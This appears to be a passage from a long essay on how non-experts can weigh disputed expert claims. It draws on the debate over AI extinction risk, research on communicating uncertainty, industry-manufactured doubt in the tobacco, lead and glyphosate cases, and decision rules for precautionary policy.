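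Checking experts' interests gives reason to doubt both sides. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggests that established companies could use the fear to obtain regulations that they can afford to comply with and new competitors cannot. That motive could apply to the chief executives who called for a slowdown, but hardly to university researchers who say the same thing. The companies also have an obvious interest in concluding that no slowdown is needed, since one would cost them money. Goldman advises using interests when one side is clearly more compromised than the other, but an outsider would struggle to say which side that is here.

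*Costly signals* are actions that require a larger sacrifice than someone would make if they did not mean what they said. Coxon left Anthropic before gaining full rights to his shares. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. His sacrifice was probably smaller than it seems, because he also said that he no longer saw much future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing.

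Like the support from Coxon's colleagues, such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. They also can't be used to compare the two sides fairly, because a researcher who thinks the danger is negligible, however sincere, has no reason to resign over it.

The 2023 statement had many distinguished signers, but some of their signatures may add little evidence, because many worried researchers have read the same few authors, worked at the same companies and seen one another's names on earlier letters. The skeptics share influences too. An outsider could give more weight to people who changed their minds, or who came from another field and looked for mistakes in the argument. Even then, the number of signers isn't evidence for any particular probability, because the statement didn't give one.

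In the fall of 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued publicly about the dangers of AI, which let outsiders see how each side responds to objections. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that live debates are confrontational and do not help anyone find the truth, and instead published an open letter with reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed about live debates, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and set out to answer it. Pinker continued the argument in November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

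To their credit, neither man just repeated himself like the critic of evolution in Anderson's example, so her test cannot distinguish between them. The test mostly identifies people who have stopped answering objections, and in an ongoing dispute between competent people, both sides usually have an answer. The outsider then has to judge whether the answers are any good, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

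### Gowers and the layers of argument

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medalist, publicly tried to decide which experts to believe in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), an essay published in October. He is not an expert on the subject and had worried more about climate change. He had recently joined the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and he wrote the essay for people in roughly the position he had been in a little earlier.

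He describes a debate like this one as a stack of layers. The first layer is the objections that first occur to people, the second is the usual replies, the third is replies to those replies, and so on. In January 2025, he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He mainly argued that AI could want to kill everyone only if it had wants, and that it was far from clear that it could have them. He now considers his arguments from that time little more than first-layer objections, of no interest to someone who had answered them many times.

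Gowers asks his readers to notice that the second layer exists, without asking them to accept it. He says that anyone who dismisses the danger for a first-layer reason needs an answer to the standard reply. An outsider can follow this advice without settling the whole dispute. It works equally well against first-layer arguments for the danger, such as the claim that AI must be about to kill us because the people who build it are frightened.

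His comparison with climate change is less reassuring than it looks. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a first-layer argument whose refutation takes two seconds to find. The second layer of the climate debate contains measurements and established physics, whereas many of the replies in the AI dispute are themselves arguments about systems that nobody has built, and other experts reject them. A reply to an objection may be wrong, and one side may have more layers only because it has spent more time on the subject.

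What Gowers read also matters. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours, and he had planned the essay around a paper that Tsimerman wrote with Andrew Critch about ways AI might cause extinction. All four authors are on the worried side. Someone who started with Pinker and Marcus might have reached a different view. But Gowers admits to a bias in the other direction. He had long avoided the subject, partly because he feared he would be unable to face his young grandson if he came to believe in a 30% risk and did little about it.

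Most people lack the time or ability to read the arguments as closely as Gowers did. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls settling an expert dispute for oneself extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Even Gowers ended up "far too uncertain" to recommend a position.

### What uncertainty and disagreement do to trust

Scientists often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total. In one version, everyone read that about 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some also read that the number could be anywhere from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

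Effect sizes here are given as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly (*d* = −0.15) and had practically no effect on trust in its source (−0.03). The vague verbal statement lowered trust in the number more (−0.55) and trust in the source a little (−0.21). In a further experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range had no detectable effect on trust in the number or its source.

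Later studies had similar results for trust in the source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found no effect of ranges on trust in the source among 10,519 people who read COVID-19 statistics. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect; 23 of the 28 showed none.

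So Sencer could probably have told the public that the odds were 2% to 20% without losing much trust. But this extrapolates from an unemployment range that was only about 5% either side of the estimate and concerned a fact about the present. Nobody knows whether people would react as calmly to a forecast of extinction ranging from well under 1% to over 50%.

Such a range also reflects disagreement between experts, which seems to have worse effects than the uncertainty of a single estimate. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by four kinds of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge, numerical ranges and probabilities, disagreement among experts or findings, and the general possibility that the science may change. Most of the harmful effects on belief and credibility came from experiments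 on disagreement, none of which found a positive effect. The review found no negative effects from numerical ranges, though this slightly overstates the case, since van der Bles and colleagues found an effect of −0.15 when they pooled their experiments.

Disagreement among experts may be less of a concern than it sounds. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and put the effect of disagreement at only −0.12. People may also be more comfortable with disagreement in principle than when two virologists give them opposite advice. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that about two-thirds of respondents in German surveys in 2020 agreed that scientists' controversies about the coronavirus were helpful because they help the right results to prevail.

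Hiding the disagreement also carries a risk. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines worked less well than a government representative had first said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had first received a message that admitted uncertainty.

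### Balance, consensus and support for policy

Journalists can create the appearance of disagreement by quoting one expert on each side. Anderson cites an analysis of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in which nearly 60% of articles on climate change suggested uncertainty about its existence or causes, compared with 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland.

In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler reported experiments on whether people can correct for this *false balance* if they know how many experts are on each side. All participants saw how many members of a panel of economists took each side on various issues, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less sharply between issues on which nearly all the economists agreed and issues on which they were divided.

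A debate between one worried and one skeptical AI researcher distorts the picture less, because the field really is divided.

Telling people that experts agree changes their estimate of that agreement much more than their views on policy. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The message moderately corrected people's estimates of the scientific consensus (*d* = 0.47). It raised their own belief in climate change only slightly (*d* = 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the question) and did not detectably raise their support for public action. The participants were convenience samples, and many had probably heard the message before, which leaves less room for an effect.

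The drop from 0.47 to nearly nothing is understandable, because a person may accept that scientists agree and still doubt them, or believe them and still think a carbon tax is unfair or useless. However, *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* reports that in surveys, people who believe scientists disagree about climate change are less willing to endorse policies to address it. Someone who already dislikes a policy has a motive to think the science is unsettled, so opposition to the policy may partly cause the belief that scientists disagree.

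Expert consensus can even backfire. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study in which stronger agreement among experts raised support for environmental policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among people who did not, possibly because they suspected collusion. A joint appeal from the leaders of AI companies might meet the same suspicion, since 74% of Americans place little or no trust in those leaders.

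### Precaution as evidence of danger

Outsiders can also draw conclusions from what the authorities do, and a precaution may worry them even though it shows that somebody is looking after them. In two experiments published by Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz in 2005, participants read about possible health risks from mobile phones' electromagnetic fields, and some also read about precautionary measures. Learning of the measures tended to increase people's sense of risk, and it did not increase their trust in the protection of public health. In a British survey reported by Julie Barnett and colleagues in 2007, people tended to find the government's precautionary advice on mobile phones worrying rather than reassuring.

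This reaction can be reasonable. An outsider who assumes that officials know more than she does can treat a precaution as another expert opinion and ask how likely they would have been to take it if there were no danger. The precaution should alarm her if officials act only on strong evidence, but it should hardly change her mind if they act even on weak evidence because the measure is little trouble. The British advice rested on weak evidence, but a parent who read that children should make only essential calls could easily have assumed the evidence was strong.

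Wiedemann and colleagues later repeated the experiment in nine countries with several kinds of precaution, and found only partial support for the idea that precautions raise perceived risk. The effects were weaker than in the early studies and differed between countries, but there was still no sign that precautions calmed people. In a Canadian study that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, participants read conflicting opinions about a fictitious microorganism in tap water. Their trust in the government was marginally higher when it presented the microorganism as a potential risk and recommended precautions. A precaution could therefore increase both trust and fear.

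## Honest dissent and manufactured doubt

Outsiders who hear two experts disagree usually assume that both formed their opinions by studying the evidence. In several disputes about health and the environment, companies with money at stake arranged part of the disagreement. Lawsuits later forced some of them to release internal letters and memos, which record how they did it.

### How companies produced doubt

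The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway open *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) with the tobacco industry's response to evidence that smoking causes cancer. In December 1953, after an experiment linked tobacco tar to cancer in mice, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and agreed on a joint campaign. They set up a committee that paid scientists to study other possible causes of lung cancer, which let the companies say the question was still open. Project Syndicate quotes a tobacco executive's summary of the strategy, "Doubt is our product". By the early 1960s, some of the companies' own scientists had privately accepted that smoking causes cancer, which makes the public denials hard to excuse as honest dissent.

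The companies could gain a great deal without winning the scientific argument. As the epidemiologist David Michaels says in Pacific Standard's *The Doubt Makers*, "If you establish controversy, you can fight over the science" and avoid dealing with the policy. One of his examples is beryllium, a metal whose dust scars the lungs. The US government did not tighten its 1949 limit for private workplaces until 2017.

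Demanding certainty is an easy way to keep a controversy going. Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008), in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, point out that most scientific findings are probabilistic. If an agency may act only when the evidence is unambiguous, its opponents can defeat or postpone most regulations, often for decades. In a separate article, *SCAMming environmental policy*, Freudenburg gives an example from December 2004. A US task force, unsure that prescription drugs from Canada were safe, recommended that importing them remain illegal. The next day the Forest Service, unsure that logging would harm the environment, dropped a requirement to study the effects of its forest plans. The same kind of uncertainty supported a ban in one case and permission in the other because each body had already decided which error it preferred to risk. The two worked under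 different laws, and the contrast does not prove bad faith.

In the dispute over leaded gasoline, the people who demanded evidence also controlled most of the research. American companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s to prevent engine knock. For decades the leading authority on its safety was Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory the industry funded. Kehoe argued that the body naturally contains some lead and can cope with it, and that critics had to show actual harm from the fuel. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Patterson then lost research contracts, and the National Research Council left him off its 1971 panel on lead in the air.

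Other researchers faced more personal attacks. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests. Two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for the lead industry later accused him of scientific misconduct. Investigators found no misconduct, although Needleman had to publish a correction. His critics had an interest in the outcome, but they were right about some of the errors.

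In a similar episode in 1996, Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had directed a research program for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, accused Benjamin Santer in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting the peer review of an international climate report. Santer, the lead author of its chapter on human influence, had revised the text in response to reviewers' comments. Seitz also wrote the letter that accompanied the climate petition Anderson examined. Few of the petition's signers claimed relevant degrees. Such petitions, along with news reports that quote one expert from each side, can make a few dissenters look like half a field. Critics made the same complaint about the US Energy Department's 2025 climate report, which had five authors.

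Oreskes and Conway mostly chose disputes in which later evidence supported the warning. A falsely accused company would probably also demand proof, pay for studies and question its accusers' motives. These tactics therefore show that a company has a lot to lose, but they are weak evidence that its product is dangerous.

### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weed killer and the main active ingredient in Roundup, which Monsanto developed. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), a branch of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", its second-highest category. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

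The usual account is that IARC and regulators answered different questions. Your Local Epidemiologist's *Glyphosate* explains that IARC assesses *hazard*, the potential to cause harm under some conditions, while regulators assess *risk*, which also depends on how much of a substance people encounter. Quillette (2026) points out that IARC puts glyphosate in the same category as red meat and working as a barber. The category reflects the strength of the evidence, not the number of cancers to expect.

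The distinction between hazard and risk explains less of the disagreement over glyphosate than people often assume. EFSA's conclusion was about hazard too, and the European Chemicals Agency, which classifies hazards without considering exposure, declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2017. The European agencies must therefore also have judged the evidence differently from IARC.

IARC and regulators reached different conclusions about glyphosate partly because they used different studies. IARC relies on publicly available research, while regulators also use unpublished studies that manufacturers submit. The economist Charles Benbrook compared the studies of genetic damage used by IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Most of the EPA's were company studies, and 99% of those found no damage, while 70% of the published studies in IARC's review found some. Benbrook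 has worked as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, but anyone can check the count. The Genetic Literacy Project (2022), which defends glyphosate, replies that governments require companies to carry out such studies. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that the studies are improper, but the companies still have an interest in the results.

IARC's rule can also exclude good evidence. Aaron Blair, who chaired its glyphosate panel, knew of unpublished data from a large American study of farmers and other pesticide users that showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at the center of the dispute. Blair later testified that these data would have made the "probably" classification less likely. The panel could not use them because they were unpublished, and the study appeared more than two years later.

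EFSA assessed pure glyphosate, while IARC also included studies of commercial weed killers, which contain other ingredients. The agencies used statistics differently, too. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice increasing doses, starting at zero, and 0, 1, 2 and 4 mice develop a certain tumor. If the chemical were harmless, an upward trend at least this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A gap at least as large as the one between the highest-dose group and the untreated group would occur about 6% of the time. With the customary cutoff of 5%, a scientist who tests for a trend reports an effect, and one who compares pairs of groups doesn't. IARC gave more weight to trends and the European assessment gave more to paired comparisons, and a scientist could honestly choose either approach.

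### What the lawsuits revealed

The dispute over glyphosate also involved a concealed interest. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate herbicide, posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their lymphoma made internal Monsanto emails public. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), an employee planning another paper suggested that Monsanto do the writing while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

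Researchers kept citing the review, which remained among the most cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate. In July 2025 Oreskes and Alexander Kaurov, who had studied its influence, asked the journal to retract it. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's chief editors, said this was the first complaint to reach him. The journal published a retraction notice that November, citing the review's unacknowledged authorship and its reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies. It also said that Monsanto may have paid the authors without their disclosing it (Nestle, 2026). Bayer replied that the review's acknowledgments had thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions. Williams's college had investigated in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rules on ghostwriting.

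Sixty-six scientists have called on the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the editor identified no scientific error. They say that the omitted studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors and that later reviews, which included those studies, reached the same conclusion. They also cite EFSA's 2017 statement that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

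They are right that hidden authorship doesn't make a conclusion false. But readers of a review rely on its authors to choose and weigh the evidence fairly, so they need to know who those authors are. The later support is also less independent than it looks. Helmut Greim, one of the 66, was the lead author of a 2015 review they cite, which openly named a Monsanto employee as a coauthor. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher is investigating that review and a 2013 paper. The papers' authors deny any ghostwriting.

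The critics have interests too, though these don't change what the Monsanto email said. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in asking for those two retractions, has been an expert witness for plaintiffs in the glyphosate lawsuits. Borgert and colleagues add that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to campaigns against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study.

An outsider can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much an exposed financial interest should matter. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that a weed killer is safe, then reads a favorable review. If she believes the reviewers would call it safe 90% of the time if it were and 30% of the time if it were not, her confidence should rise to 75%. If she then learns that the manufacturer wrote the review and would have written the same thing either way, her confidence should return to 50%. It should fall to 25% only if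 the review were equally strong evidence of danger. The concealment might lower her confidence a little further, but a company with a safe product also benefits when readers think that outsiders tested it.

EFSA and IARC would still have disagreed without the 2000 review, because they used different studies and methods. An official would be wrong to treat the emails as proof that glyphosate causes cancer, or to excuse them because the disagreement over methods is honest.

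### Glyphosate in 2026

On June 25 the US Supreme Court sided with Roundup's maker. The ruling should block thousands of lawsuits over missing cancer warnings, according to ABC13 Houston's *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller* (2026). With fewer lawsuits, such disputes could also become harder to understand. In a TerraDaily report on the retraction, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis said that the scientific literature probably contains many ghostwritten papers, but that people rarely find them without litigation.

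The EPA still considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, but a federal appeals court told it in 2022 to reconsider (E&E News, *Lee Zeldin says he won’t influence EPA’s glyphosate review*, 2026). An EPA spokesman told The New Lede that the new assessment would not rely on the retracted review (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). By September, the EPA expected to finish the assessment in early 2027 (Neeley, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, 2026).

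In November the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, part of the US health department, posted two reviews of existing studies and a summary. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) said these matched IARC's finding. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, said they basically agreed with skeptics like himself. The summary says that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" but that the effects were mostly small and did not appear in every study. Both commentators overstated how much support they had. "May be" is weaker than IARC's "probably", and the review of human studies said that chance could explain the results, which is different from finding no effect.

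Health Nerd also notes that in a large 2025 rodent study, cancers appeared mostly at a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. He calculates that an adult would have to eat 37.5 kilograms of rice containing glyphosate at the legal limit each day to reach that dose. But the limit he cites for rice is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, so the correct amount is 37.5 tonnes. The correction makes his reassurance about food much stronger, but that reassurance does not cover workers who spray the chemical.

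The new reviews may also be biased. The institute is part of the department run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who spent years arguing that glyphosate is dangerous. That is a reason to check the reviews carefully, and anyone can do so because they list the studies they used. On December 5, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

### Criteria for harmful dissent

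Philosophers have tried to define when dissent damages science. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, give four conditions and hold that dissent from a scientific conclusion is harmful if it meets all of them:

1. Wrongly rejecting the conclusion would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
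3. The dissenters refuse to accept risks to producers, such as the cost of needless regulation, and accept risks to the public instead.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The tobacco campaign meets all four criteria. People died when smokers rejected the conclusion that cigarettes cause cancer, while the companies kept the profits. Such dissent can harm research even if it convinces no scientist, because researchers lose time answering it and may avoid a subject that attracts personal attacks.

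Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object, most fully in their book *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), that nobody can apply such criteria reliably. Good critics sometimes challenge the established standards, and people disagree about which consequences are severe. If scientists can discredit dissent by calling it harmful, honest critics may keep quiet. Patterson's case shows why this is a serious worry. The third condition should have protected him, since he wanted to reduce a risk to the public, but the experts who would have applied the criteria in 1965 had learned much of what they knew about lead from Kehoe.

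*On epistemically detrimental dissent* makes a different objection, arguing that hidden agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for harmful dissent. Its essential ingredients are instead skewed science and the effective spread of that science to the public. This seems right about motives, because a sincere crank with a large audience can do as much damage as a paid one. Outsiders can also investigate these ingredients more easily than a person's intentions. But somebody still has to decide which science is skewed, so de Melo-Martín and Intemann's worry remains.

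Disclosing who funded and wrote a study is a safer remedy than suppressing its argument. The glyphosate retraction went beyond disclosure, but it was mainly a penalty for breaking authorship rules. Other papers concluding that glyphosate is safe remain in print, and scientists are free to write more.

### Motives in the AI dispute

People on both sides of the AI dispute accuse their opponents of serving commercial interests. Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of exceptional men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that warnings of extinction add to it by making those creations seem more powerful. Others see the warnings as a bid for favorable rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means an industry gains control of the rules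 meant to restrain it.

Ball's history of the idea counts against the claim that the industry invented it. He traces the warnings to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. He also says that the companies now seem to believe the story. If so, the warnings are unlike the tobacco companies' denials, which some of their own scientists knew to be false. The equivalent for AI would be internal messages in which executives called the danger imaginary. The evidence from inside the companies so far suggests the opposite, since Coxon and his colleagues said that people there are sincerely afraid.

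The lobbying record gives mixed support to the charge of regulatory capture. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most of the burden would have fallen on large companies, which doesn't fit the claim that they wanted regulation to crush small competitors. OpenAI looks more like a company that supports regulation in general but resists specific laws, which could be marketing or just ordinary reluctance to pay for compliance.

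The opposite charge, that people deny the danger to protect their investments, has a similar weakness. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, and its cofounder Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI would not kill us. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Andreessen would gain from being believed whether or not he is right. His assurance should count for little, like the manufacturer's review of its weed killer, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics who also reject policies based on extinction forecasts, and Andreessen's investments are no reason to discount their arguments.

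Money also supports the worried side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Most of these interests are public, unlike Monsanto's part in the 2000 review, so outsiders can take them into account. Outsiders have more trouble checking the evidence AI companies present about their own models, and the companies redact some of that evidence.

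Biddle and Leuschner's criteria don't settle which side is behaving badly. They apply to dissent from a widely held conclusion, and AI experts have not reached one about extinction. Extinction forecasting also has few established standards to violate. The third condition could apply to an investor who dismisses the danger to avoid regulation, but never to someone who exaggerates it. Yet an exaggerated warning can also harm other people, such as patients who wait longer for a drug that AI might have helped to find.

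Freudenburg's example from 2004 suggests a test of whether people on either side hold their own claims to the standard of proof they demand from their opponents. Someone who rejects every restriction until researchers prove that AI will cause a catastrophe fails this test if they accept a developer's word that its system is safe. So does someone who wants developers to prove that their systems can never cause a catastrophe but accepts a 10% estimate of extinction without asking how anyone arrived at it.

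## From disputed evidence to a decision: rules for precaution

People who demand the same standard of proof from both sides still have to decide how high it should be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. A scientist should have very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but could accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

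A common reply is that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability, as AI experts do in surveys, and leave the decision to officials. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting that the number is right. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, added that inductive risk arises much earlier, when scientists choose methods and classify data. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting doubtful growths as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while not counting them makes it more likely that people will get sick. Douglas told MSUToday that scientists writing about dioxin continually justified such choices by their concern about over- or underregulation. An official who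 receives only the final probability cannot see those choices.

In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, Shrader-Frechette considers it more appropriate for pure science to minimize false positives, or findings of harm where there is none. When public health is at stake, many philosophers would rather avoid false negatives, which miss real harm. Some would do so by giving evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this will eventually distort people's beliefs about the world. Toxicologists have a better method, which is to take the dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set a limit for people. This lowers the permitted dose without changing their beliefs about the danger. Officials can likewise leave a disputed probability estimate unchanged and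 adjust how high it must be before they act.

### Weighing expected costs

The simplest way to set that threshold is to compare expected costs. Suppose there is a chance *p* of a loss *L*, and a measure that costs *C* would cut that chance by a fraction *r*. The expected loss is *pL* without the measure and *p*(1 − *r*)*L* with it, so the measure saves *prL* on average. It is worth its cost if *prL* is greater than *C*, which means that

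*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

If *C* is 1, *r* is 0.2 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 0.38%, which is too low to justify this measure, while the AI experts' was 3%, which is high enough. But if *L* is 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.25% and both estimates justify the measure. An official could then decide on it without resolving the almost eightfold difference between the two groups.

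Even when *L* is 1,000, the official may not have to choose between the two groups. The measure brings a net benefit of 5 if the AI experts are right and a net loss of only 0.24 if the superforecasters are. A weighted average that gives the AI experts' estimate just 5% of the weight is 0.51%, slightly above the threshold.

These results depend on *r*, which experts may dispute as much as *p*. With *C* at 1 and *L* at 1,000:

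| How much the measure cuts the chance (*r*) | Threshold for *p* | Justified at 0.38%? | Justified at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | No | No |
| 20% | 0.5% | No | Yes |
| 30% | 0.33% | Yes | Yes |
| Less than zero | None | No | No |

The last row covers a measure that backfires, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do. If they are right, a higher estimate of the danger strengthens the case against those restrictions.

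An official who is unsure about both *p* and *r* also can't multiply her average estimates. Suppose she thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, *p* is 5.8% and the measure would achieve nothing. If it is easy, *p* is 0.2% and the measure would cut the danger by 40%. Multiplying her averages, 3% for *p* and 20% for *r*, suggests a saving of 6. But because the measure works only where there is little danger, the true expected saving is 0.4, which is less than the measure costs. This matters for AI because some of the most worried experts also doubt that modest safety rules would help.

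### Rules that do without probabilities

The expected-cost rule requires numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can supply. Under *maximin*, an official needs only to rank the possible outcomes and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin can be far too cautious. Suppose option A is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while option B is worth 15 if they go well and 5 if they go badly. An official using maximin would choose A, even if things have a 99% chance of going well.

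The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the likelihoods of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

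Tokson argues that officials should use maximin for AI, because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's attack on the estimates helps Tokson's case, since it suggests that AI meets Gardiner's first condition. AI also meets the third, because extinction is plainly unacceptable. The second is doubtful, because someone with an incurable disease might care about faster medical progress more than anything else. Experts also disagree about whether extinction from AI is a credible threat, so the original dispute extends to whether AI meets the fourth condition.

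Maximin has a more basic problem when a measure reduces a danger without removing it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Experts disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, and the chemical would certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5:

| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
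|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin favors doing nothing. Under another rule, *minimax regret*, the official compares each outcome with the best she could have achieved if the same expert opinion were right. Her regret from adding the chemical would be at most 5, the harm to the animals. Her regret from doing nothing could be as high as 7, if the chemical would have saved the lake. Minimax regret therefore favors adding it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

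Strict maximin also favors doing nothing about AI if some experts think a restriction would prevent a catastrophe, some think there is no danger, and some think the catastrophe will happen anyway. The worst outcome of restricting AI is then the catastrophe plus the cost of the restriction, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is the catastrophe alone. Tokson's argument therefore needs either a measure certain to prevent the catastrophe or a decision rule other than maximin. Minimax regret would support the restriction whenever the preventable loss is more than twice the restriction's cost. But it would support it even if only one odd expert thought the restriction would prevent a catastrophe, so it also needs some test of credibility.

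The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a way to set that test. He starts from the principle that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. To apply it, officials specify a harm, the evidence they require and a precaution, and must then adjust these to one another. Steel calls this *proportionality*, though courts use the same name for a different test. Steel's version has two parts. *Consistency* means that the principle must not also count against the precaution it recommends, and *efficiency* means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test.

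If officials acted to prevent every conceivable catastrophe, they would have to stop AI development because it might kill everyone, and continue it because it might prevent a deadly pandemic. Steel would have them raise the standard of evidence just far enough to remove the contradiction. For example, they might require a mechanism that researchers have partly observed in existing systems. If only one of the two scenarios met that standard, they could act on it. If both did, they would have to raise the standard again or find a precaution with fewer dangers of its own.

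### Taking every expert into account

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precaution is incoherent as a decision rule, and he thinks it works better as a guide to what officials should believe than to what they should do. Boyer-Kassem (2017) disputes the charge of incoherence in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Others object that Peterson assumed people could list every outcome and compare how likely each one is, when precaution is mostly for cases where they can't.

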